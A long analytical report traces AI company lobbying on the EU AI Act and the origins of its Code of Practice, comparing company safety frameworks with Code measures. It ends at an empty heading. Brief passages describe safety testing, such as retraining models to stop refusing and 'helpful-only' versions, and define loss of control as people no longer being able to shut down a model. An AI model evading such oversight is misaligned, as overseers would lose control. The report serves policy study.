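Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, according to documents obtained by TIME (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The Commission recorded that they were worried the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees had not said "what good regulation should look like".

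In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper with specific amendments. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes. It then described its existing safeguards at length. Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's own servers, so the company could review who signed up and cut off repeated abuse. It scrutinized applications in fields such as law, medicine and finance more closely. It would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might allow using it to suggest wording for a job advertisement. OpenAI did not allow its image generator, DALL·E, to depict specific individuals.

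OpenAI called this approach "industry-leading" and said that, despite such measures, the draft might cover all its general-purpose systems by default. OpenAI was therefore using its voluntary practices to argue against a legal category a year before any major developer published a safety framework.

The French draft exempted a provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. Another clause cancelled the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, since a company that never looked would have no such reasons. It proposed deleting the clause and exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. OpenAI said it already assessed and countered misuse.

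The objection to the clause has some merit, but OpenAI's wording would have made the safety measures a condition for avoiding the high-risk requirements rather than a duty for every provider. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticised the paper on these grounds. He told Perrigo that companies boast about their safety work but refuse when lawmakers propose to make it "a regulatory floor".

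The white paper contained three other main requests. The table compares all four with the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament later adopted.

| OpenAI's request | What the later drafts did |
|---|---|
| Replace the clause on expected misuse | The Council kept it in December 2022 |
| Drop a proposal in Parliament to treat AI text and video that could pass as authentic as high-risk | Parliament left it out in June 2023 |
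| Let providers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules | The Council's definition of a "substantial modification" had no such exemption |
| Limit the high-risk entries for education and employment to uses with a material effect on people's opportunities | The Council excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament's text had a similar exemption |

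Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of advocacy groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" on the proposal about authentic-looking content. Leufer thought the new exemption for systems that only assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the overview, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that the company supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

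The white paper is a documented route for company influence, and it came before the texts in the table. But the Council rejected the amendment with the most distinctive wording, and the requests that succeeded had other supporters. Axel Voss, a conservative member of Parliament, opposed labelling text generators high-risk because that would cover many harmless activities. The Council said its "purely accessory" test was meant to leave out systems unlikely to cause serious harm.

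Other lobbyists also sought changes to the misuse clause. Bitkom (2022), Germany's digital industry association, wanted a supplier to lose the exemption if it promoted its system for high-risk uses. OpenAI also welcomed a power for the Commission to remove entries from the high-risk list, and the Council's position kept that power. The Czech presidency had proposed it in July 2022, two months before the white paper, so OpenAI's support cannot explain its origin. The documents prove that OpenAI tried to weaken the text. They also show that two later changes matched its requests, but not that the requests caused them.

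### Parliament's foundation models

Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. In March 2023 Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who jointly led its work, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered that month, the most of any month in the period it studied. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four of these meetings each. Of the 277 such meetings registered in 2023 through mid-October, 185 were with industry and trade associations. Microsoft told the Commission in March that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology".

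Parliament then dropped the proposal. Its position of 14 June 2023 created a category of "foundation models", a term from a Stanford University paper for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. These models would not be high-risk by default. Under a new Article 28b, their providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that the models' output came from AI, design the models to avoid producing illegal content, and publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

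Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked, and OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category. Both are consistent with company influence, but the lawmakers had other reasons to start again. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, say that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised the lawmakers, and members disagreed about how far the high-risk label should extend.

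Stanford researchers compared major providers' practices with the duties Parliament proposed and found that most providers fell short, especially on copyright and energy use. Parliament was therefore not simply writing existing practice into law, which makes it less likely that companies had dictated the article.

AI companies opposed Article 28b after Parliament's committees approved it on 11 May. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, but he soon withdrew the warning. It came too late to shape the committees' text and did not stop the full Parliament from adopting the article in June.

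### The closed negotiations

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final law in private meetings called trilogues. Google told governments in September 2023 that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models not yet on the market. Meta sent a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' working table. In place of the column for the draft agreement, it had one headed "Meta's suggestion", with new wording for dozens of provisions.

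The final Act met some of these requests. It does not require independent experts in risk management, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. Company lobbying may not explain either outcome, since the US government had also asked for looser wording on experts, and product safety law normally applies only when something goes on sale. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright disclosure duty, but the Act still requires a summary of training content. Google got only part of what it wanted on capable models, because the strictest duties apply to those models whatever their use and lighter ones apply to the rest.

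In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of the binding rules. Their joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November that it had seen, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. TechInformed reported that developers would have to produce model cards. This would have turned documentation that companies already used into a central obligation. According to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, the published information would cover intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

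The three governments wrote that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Microsoft had told the Commission something very similar in March, but the Commission's own reasoning in 2021 was also similar, so the wording does not show where the governments got the idea.

Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was the co-founding adviser of Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring. He argued publicly that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models, and he helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, against the rules. The French government also complained that the rules were too strict.

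Accounts from the time also say that Aleph Alpha, a German developer, pressured the government in Berlin. Less evidence is available about its role, and none of it shows a public campaign like O's.

Mistral probably had influence, because a named person with access and a clear interest took a public position that his former colleagues in government then adopted. This isn't proof, since France and Germany wanted AI industries of their own and might have protected them without being asked. A draft of the joint paper with a company's edits, or minutes of a meeting where officials adopted the company's wording, would be much stronger evidence.

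### The December compromise

Spain, which held the Council's presidency during the last weeks of negotiation, combined the earlier texts in a proposal of 28 November (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). All providers of general-purpose models would have duties on documentation, copyright and model evaluation, and providers of models with systemic risk would have more. Providers could show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved. According to a footnote, a recital (part of the law's explanatory introduction) would cover the possibility of using model cards.

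The three governments had asked for both codes and model cards ten days earlier. But the EU had long used codes to regulate technology, including under its data protection law and the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also compares the two levels of duties to the Digital Services Act's stricter rules for the largest platforms. The Spanish text contains a number characteristic of EU law. It presumed that a model had a significant market impact once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms, uses the same threshold for business users. Much of the structure could therefore have come from existing European law without any help from AI companies.

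Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December after long final talks. The three governments did not get their main demand, because the duties were binding and the Commission could fine providers. Codes remained as a way to meet those duties, which set up the later dispute over what the code should contain. Free and open-source models without systemic risk received exemptions, which helped Mistral and other companies that released their models openly. The Spanish draft had required every provider to evaluate its models, but the deal required this only for models with systemic risk. These outcomes suited Mistral, but open-source developers and several governments also wanted them.

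The compute threshold moved in the opposite direction. The Spanish text presumed that models above 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities, and the deal lowered the figure to 10^25. This brought more models under the stricter duties, so it is hard to explain as a concession to companies that wanted fewer models covered.

The idea of a compute threshold came from outside the EU institutions. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and cites a July 2023 paper that offered 10^26 as an example. Staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote that paper. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number for reporting duties, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) calls the first such threshold in operation. The 2025 paper also notes that some AI companies had supported the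 idea. The Spanish draft may have taken 10^26 from either the July 2023 paper or the executive order, so company researchers probably had some indirect influence on the method.

They do not explain the final number. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators had discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission said afterwards that the aim was to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also said that lawmakers had not discussed whether particular models, such as GPT-4, would qualify.

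Observers disagreed about whether the threshold was too high or too low. The day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called it too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Three months later, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that it would cover far more companies than regulators had expected. He guessed that Mistral's newest large model already exceeded it, in which case any protection Mistral gained from the threshold had lasted less than three months.

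## Which parts of the Code of Practice came from companies' own safety frameworks?

The Act left it to the Code to specify which dangerous abilities companies should test for, how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy on these questions before the drafters started work.

The Code's central procedure very probably came from companies' own safety frameworks and the research behind them. Under this procedure, a company sets capability thresholds, decides in advance which safeguards each one requires, and holds back any model it cannot make safe enough. The rules on incidents, management and reporting to the regulator mostly came from elsewhere.

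### What the safety and security chapter requires

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is 40 pages long and has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. It requires each signatory to start by writing a safety and security framework. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release.

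Suppose a company is training a model that might help people make biological weapons. The Code takes it through these steps:

1. During development, the company runs light, often automated tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute.
2. Before release, it writes scenarios of how the model could contribute to an attack and tests the model more thoroughly. Its testers have to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the dangerous ability, for instance by retraining the model to stop refusing requests.
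3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A verbal score such as "moderate" is enough.
4. It compares the results with its systemic risk tiers, the Code's term for capability thresholds. It adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it may not proceed until the risk is acceptable.
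6. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives some outside researchers free access to it. The company normally updates the reports on its most capable models every six months.

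Under the Code, each signatory defines its own tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, called for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final text has no such provision, so companies choose their own thresholds, as they did under their voluntary frameworks.

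### The closest matches

In August 2024, about three months before the Code's first draft, METR, the non-profit that had helped develop responsible scaling policies, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It described the elements shared by the three existing frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The second edition (March 2025) covered 12 companies and is the source of most of the company wording below. The dates given for Anthropic's wording are those of the edition, and some of the wording is older.

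| Element | Company policy before the Code | Code of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework document | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Measure 1.1: "a state-of-the-art Framework" |
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic, March 2025: a threshold shows "when we need to upgrade our protections" | Measure 4.1: tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" |
| Safeguards fixed in advance | Anthropic, March 2025: "Required Safeguards tell us what standard should apply" | Measure 1.1: safeguards needed "once each systemic risk tier is reached" |
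| Go or no-go decisions | OpenAI, December 2023: only models scoring "medium" or lower after safeguards "can be deployed" | Measure 4.2: companies "will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable |
| Reports on each model | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | Measure 7.2: "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks |
| Protection of model weights | Google DeepMind, February 2025: security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" or higher | Measure 6.1: protection against "non-state external threats" and "insider threats" |
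| Named responsibility | Anthropic, March 2025: a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Measure 8.1: for example, "a Chief Risk Officer" |
| Outside evaluation | OpenAI, December 2023: audits by "qualified, independent third-parties" | Appendix 3.5: tests by "independent external evaluators", with two exceptions |
| Updates | Anthropic, March 2025: "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log" | Measure 1.3: a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" |

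Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, defines security levels (SL) from 1 to 5.

Some of these matches are weak evidence of borrowing, since almost any safety policy will name someone responsible and provide for updates. The second, third and fourth rows are stronger evidence because they fit together the same way in the Code and in the companies' frameworks. In both, a measured ability triggers a safeguard chosen beforehand, and the company holds the model back if the safeguard isn't ready. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies and conditions for halting deployment in eight.

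Several of the 12 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, published their policies around February 2025, after two drafts of the Code had appeared. They could have taken ideas from the drafts, so similarities between their policies and the Code do not show who had an idea first. But METR drew its nine elements from the three policies it studied in August 2024, so companies had the main components before the drafters published anything.

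The third edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) prints passages from the Code beside company policies. This makes similarities easy to find, but they can mislead readers about where the Code came from. The edition uses versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks published after the Code, and those companies may have adjusted their wording to match it. Between the March and December editions, the number of policies with accountability measures rose from 10 to 12.

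### Details that point to particular policies

The second draft of the Code called for companies to reassess risks at set milestones during training, such as "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute". That example was the most distinctive detail, but it is missing from the final Code. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used it for their fourfold and sixfold triggers. OpenAI's policy of December 2023 called for new tests after a twofold increase, and Naver, a South Korean company, used a sixfold one.

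The choice affects how often models are tested. If a new model had 16 times the effective compute of the last one tested, OpenAI's rule would trigger tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the old level, Anthropic's at 4 and 16, and a sixfold rule only at 6.

The draft's range therefore runs from OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's, in the same unusual unit. The drafters probably borrowed the figures, though they could have picked two and four as round numbers. They could have borrowed them without consulting either policy directly, since METR had already collected excerpts from both in one document. The final Code sets no multiple and lets companies define trigger points by time, compute, stage of development or other measures.

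Some vocabulary also came from AI laboratories. Samwald and colleagues tell companies to give evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version". A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The term became common through Anthropic's research in 2022 and would not have come from an older field of regulation. By 2025 outside researchers used it too, so its use shows familiarity with the laboratories' methods but not necessarily with a particular policy.

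The origin of the Code's changelog requirement is less clear. Among the passages on updates that METR collected from the 12 policies, only Anthropic's mentions a changelog. But software developers have kept changelogs for decades, and the Code also requires them for Model Reports.

The Code has lighter requirements for a model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a model already considered safe, if there are no other signs of greater risk. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a similar rule, under which it presumes that its model is below a threshold if an outside model known to be below that threshold scores higher. The Code's rule did not come from G42's, because G42 published its framework in February 2025 and the drafters had already suggested in December 2024 that companies could test less when a model closely resembled an existing one.

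The Code's security rules probably resemble the companies' own because both drew on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which classifies attackers by their resources. Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic both cited the report in their frameworks, and the Code names it as an example of relevant guidance. The Code defines the outside attackers that companies must defend against as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND had described its third class of attacker in almost the same words, with a budget of up to $1 million, so the drafters appear to have taken the definition from the report.

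### What the drafters wrote about their sources

The AI Office received 427 submissions in its first consultation, before drafting began, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also mentions a separate workshop for model providers on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the Code's first draft came out.

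The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) names contributions to the public consultation as a basis for the draft. None of the drafters' six guiding principles, as listed in DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI* (2024), refers to company practice. One of them is alignment with "international approaches", which Article 56 of the Act requires the drafters to take into account.

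The drafters were more open in December about drawing on company practice. The opening statement of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists "industry best practice" and the experience of providers among the sources that informed their work. It also names research on AI governance, international approaches and earlier EU codes, such as the one on disinformation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats most of this list but leaves out the EU codes.

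The second draft is more specific. It would have required companies to keep their frameworks up to date by considering the best known procedures, "taking into account other Frameworks or similar policies that are publicly available". At the time, such policies came mainly from AI companies, so the drafters knew of them and wanted signatories to learn from them. The final text defines "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so companies' conduct still helps set the standard.

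The drafters also described how requirements could work: if a model has capability X, the company puts safeguards Y in place. The companies' frameworks follow the same basic logic. But neither opening statement credits a particular measure to a company, and the final chapter doesn't name any company's policy.

Anthropic claimed credit when it announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, writing that the mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". The dates and the similarities support a version of this claim, but Anthropic had an interest in making it. A company that appears to have written the model for a European law looks responsible to customers and officials, and it faces lower costs if the law resembles what it already does. The announcement also doesn't identify any measure that came from Anthropic's policy or describe how the idea reached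 the drafters, so it shows how Anthropic saw the Code but is weak independent evidence of where the Code came from.

### People and papers between the companies and the Code

METR is the most likely intermediary for the framework as a whole, because its 2024 comparison turned three differently organised documents into a common list that would have been convenient for anyone drafting a general rule. But no available record shows that the drafters used it. In August 2025, METR released a sample framework that took most of its content from the Code and some from *Common Elements* (METR, 2025), but this shows only that the two sets of requirements are compatible.

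The connection through research papers is better documented, because two of the nine people who wrote the safety chapter had worked on papers with company staff. In May 2023, before any major developer had a safety framework, a group led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, later chaired the Code's group on technical safeguards, and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance.

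Anderljung was also the lead author of the July 2023 paper that suggested a compute threshold, and that paper had co-authors from companies too. Bengio had separately called for the companies' approach to become general practice. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he and other academics urged AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures they will take if their models show certain dangerous abilities. The drafters used the same phrase that December.

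The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio and Anderljung, partly for their independence, and required them to have no financial interests in the matter. Their earlier work doesn't mean that they represented the companies, but it does make it hard to separate company ideas from academic ones. A measure could have gone from a joint paper into both Anthropic's policy and the Code without anyone copying Anthropic. The companies would still have contributed to the measure through their researchers.

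### What the Code added

The Code adds most to companies' frameworks in what it requires them to show the regulator. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of approving the framework or any update to it. Model Reports must also be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Companies had promised governments much less. Anthropic said it would notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protections, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share information" with authorities if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk.

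The Code also calls for each company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. OpenAI's 2023 policy had mentioned models "forecasted to reach" a risk level, and Google DeepMind designed its tests to give early warning. The METR compilation contains no promise by any of the 12 companies to write down a timeline and justify it to someone outside the company.

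The Code's yearly checks had precedents in companies' own frameworks. Under the Code, a company must assess at least every 12 months whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. METR's excerpts show that Anthropic had already promised to have a third party review its compliance about once a year. G42 planned a yearly outside review of whether its framework was adequate. Anthropic's promise was stricter in one respect, since the Code lets companies do the assessment themselves. The Code added a common minimum for every signatory.

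The Code normally requires outside testing, whereas Google DeepMind had written only that it "may use additional external evaluators". A company needs independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe, or it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while few organisations can do this work. The Code also protects outside researchers who study models after release. A company may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

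Companies had procedures for responding to incidents, such as Amazon's for fixing newly discovered ways around its safeguards. The Code adds deadlines for an initial report to the authorities, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
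| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These deadlines follow a pattern found in other EU law. The Act's rules for high-risk systems set limits of 2 days for infrastructure failures, 10 days for deaths and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices uses the same three periods, although its two-day limit applies to serious threats to public health. Article 55 of the Act itself requires incident reporting, so company practice isn't needed to explain this part of the Code.

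### The four risks every signatory must assess

The Code requires companies to look for any systemic risk their models may pose, and names four that they must always assess. The counts below come from the list of risks in METR's March 2025 edition and include policies that covered only part of a category.

| Specified risk | Meaning | Company policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging | 11 |
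| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | 2 by name, 6 more through related abilities |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | 9 |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers | 2 |

The related abilities in the second row include a model copying itself to other computers and automating AI research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic and Amazon listed automated research as a separate danger, while OpenAI and Microsoft included it under model autonomy. The Code places automated research under loss of control.

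In the second draft, the drafters explained how they had chosen their list, which then had a fifth entry for large-scale illegal discrimination. They considered whether "existing work by some general-purpose AI model providers", scientists or others had shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed, so company practice helped a risk qualify. They also considered whether international documents recognised the risk, and named four examples, which were documents from the G7 group of governments, the United Nations and the OECD, and an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio had chaired.

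The descriptions of the first and third risks can be traced to companies' promises to the White House in July 2023, which included testing for models that lowered "barriers to entry" for weapons development or helped with "vulnerability discovery" in cyberattacks. The G7 used similar language in its code of conduct that October, and the EU's lawmakers repeated much of it in recital 110 of the Act. Samwald and colleagues cite that recital as a basis for their list and use both phrases. Anthropic's policy came two months after the promises to the White House, so it was not the source of this wording. But companies did help shape the wording, since they negotiated those promises with American officials.

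Of the four risks, manipulation is the hardest to explain by company practice. Among the companies on METR's March list, only OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia covered it, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, three months before the final Code. European lawmakers had their own reasons to include it. The Act bans some manipulative uses of AI, and recital 110 mentions disinformation as a threat to democratic values. The drafters kept manipulation after OpenAI dropped persuasion, which is evidence that they did not simply follow company practice.

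### Older methods of managing risk

Aviation, nuclear power and finance had rules for preventing rare disasters long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks. The companies and the Code's drafters could both have learned from those rules, in which case similarities between the frameworks and the Code would be weaker evidence that the drafters borrowed from the companies.

Existing risk management standards explain some of the Code better than borrowing from AI companies does. The second draft states that its measures on assessing risk are meant to "align closely with existing standards in risk management". It divides the work into risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation, the same three stages in the same order as ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management. The final Code renamed the third stage but kept the sequence.

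The Code's rules on responsibility for risk resemble the "three lines" model common in finance, in which business managers own the risks they create, a separate risk department monitors them, and internal auditors check both. The Code has counterparts to all three, plus a board committee to oversee them. It also suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not run research or product development. Anthropic made one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for its policy, and the passages METR quotes describe no such separation. The Code's attention to near misses and root causes also resembles accident investigation in aviation and nuclear power.

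Older risk management explains the capability tiers much less well. Aircraft regulators limit the probability of harm, requiring that a catastrophic failure occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers lack a comparable accident record from which to calculate such a figure, so their frameworks use a model's capabilities as a substitute.

The December 2024 draft let companies define tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios or expected harm. The final Code requires tiers based on capabilities and makes risk estimates an optional addition. This moved the Code's most important measurement closer to the companies' method and further from the one used in aviation. Neither text explains the change, which could reflect company pressure or the difficulty of estimating probabilities.

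The companies had borrowed from older fields too, as Anthropic did with laboratory biosafety levels. Older ideas about risk could therefore have entered the Code both through the standards its drafters consulted and through the companies' frameworks.

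## How did companies change the Code while it was being drafted?

Companies also tried to change the Code's text directly. They answered the official surveys, met the drafters in separate workshops, and lobbied the Commission and national governments. They probably won concessions on copyright and helped get discrimination removed from the list of risks that every signatory must assess. They failed to make independent outside evaluation voluntary, and some other requirements became stricter between drafts.

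### The drafting procedure

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair the four working groups that would write the Code. One group covered transparency and copyright for all providers. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for models with systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the launch that month, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and they could comment on three drafts.

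| Text | Published | Comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None |

The third draft was about three weeks late, as Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The drafters then missed the legal deadline of 2 May, and the final text appeared only three weeks before the duties began to apply.

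Changes are hard to trace to particular companies because the AI Office kept the survey answers confidential. The feedback form for the first draft, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked participants to rate each measure, from "should be removed in its entirety" to nearly finished. It allowed 2,000 characters of comment on each transparency or copyright measure, but only 500, about 80 words, on measures for identifying systemic risk. Participants could attach longer documents. The form also asked model providers which documentation duties would cost them most and what information they already published, so the AI Office collected evidence of company practice directly.

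A few participants published their answers. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked for documentation templates, and the third draft included a standard form for documenting models. This is weak evidence that ACT influenced the draft, since almost anyone facing new paperwork might ask for a template.

### Access to the drafters

The most detailed account of the lobbying is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl published in April 2025. It draws on interviews with people involved in the process, some anonymous, and quotes confidential lobby papers from Meta, Google and Microsoft.

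They found that model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. The reported invitation list had just over 30 companies, including Mistral. Nearly half were American, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access. Sources said those organisations never received the minutes, which the organisers had promised to share.

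In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they wanted answered. During a meeting they could react with emojis, but they could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, the organisers said that only minor changes were possible by then.

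In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those participants did outnumber the developers, but most of them had fewer chances to speak to the chairs than the developers did.

The investigation also examined three organisations the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The consultancy Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which worked with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, had all the largest technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

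The investigation found no example of a contractor summarising some comments better than others, though doing so could shape a text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that in June the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU bodies.

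The investigation is good evidence that companies had better access, but weaker evidence of what they achieved with it. It contains no minutes from the provider workshops and no drafter's account of why a measure changed. The campaigners published it more than two months before the final Code, so they could not compare the companies' requests with the final text. The Commission had not replied by then, and the campaigners oppose corporate influence in EU policymaking.

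*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) claims that in the last weeks of drafting, the Commission gave a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. If so, these companies could object to changes that other participants had not seen. Paul Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year, so it is plausible that he had inside knowledge. But the article is an opinion piece that does not name the companies with early access, cite a document or identify any wording they changed.

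### How three provisions changed

The table follows the mandatory risks, outside evaluation and discrimination, the fundamental rights issue on which the drafts changed most.

| Text | Risks every signatory must assess | Outside evaluation before release | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six | Required for models with systemic risk | Always assessed |
| Second draft | Five | Required for some risks | Always assessed if large-scale and illegal |
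| Third draft | Four | Required for all identified systemic risks, with exceptions | Assessed under certain conditions |
| Final Code | Four | Required for systemic risks, with exceptions | Considered when identifying risks |

### The list of mandatory risks

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the drafters moved automated AI research under loss of control, which left five. In the third draft, they removed large-scale discrimination, and the final Code kept the remaining four.

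Google and Microsoft had asked for the removal in papers to EU governments. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, so they either coordinated or copied from a common source. The drafters may not have read either paper, but they did meet government representatives, who could have passed on the request.

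The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the drafters' own reasons for removing risks from the list. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and thought that data protection law, the EU's rules for online platforms and other parts of the Act dealt better with some of the removed risks.

The Act's definition of systemic risk gives both sides an argument. It includes harm to fundamental rights, but covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A simple program for ranking job applicants can also discriminate, so the drafters had reason to think that discrimination was not specific to advanced models. Critics could reply that one biased model built into thousands of products can discriminate on a scale that no single program could. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the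 Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, also pointed out that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

The companies asked for the change before the drafters made it, and the result closely matched their request, but the drafters also had a legal reason to make it. The lobbying probably helped, though it may only have strengthened an argument the drafters already found convincing.

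### Fundamental rights

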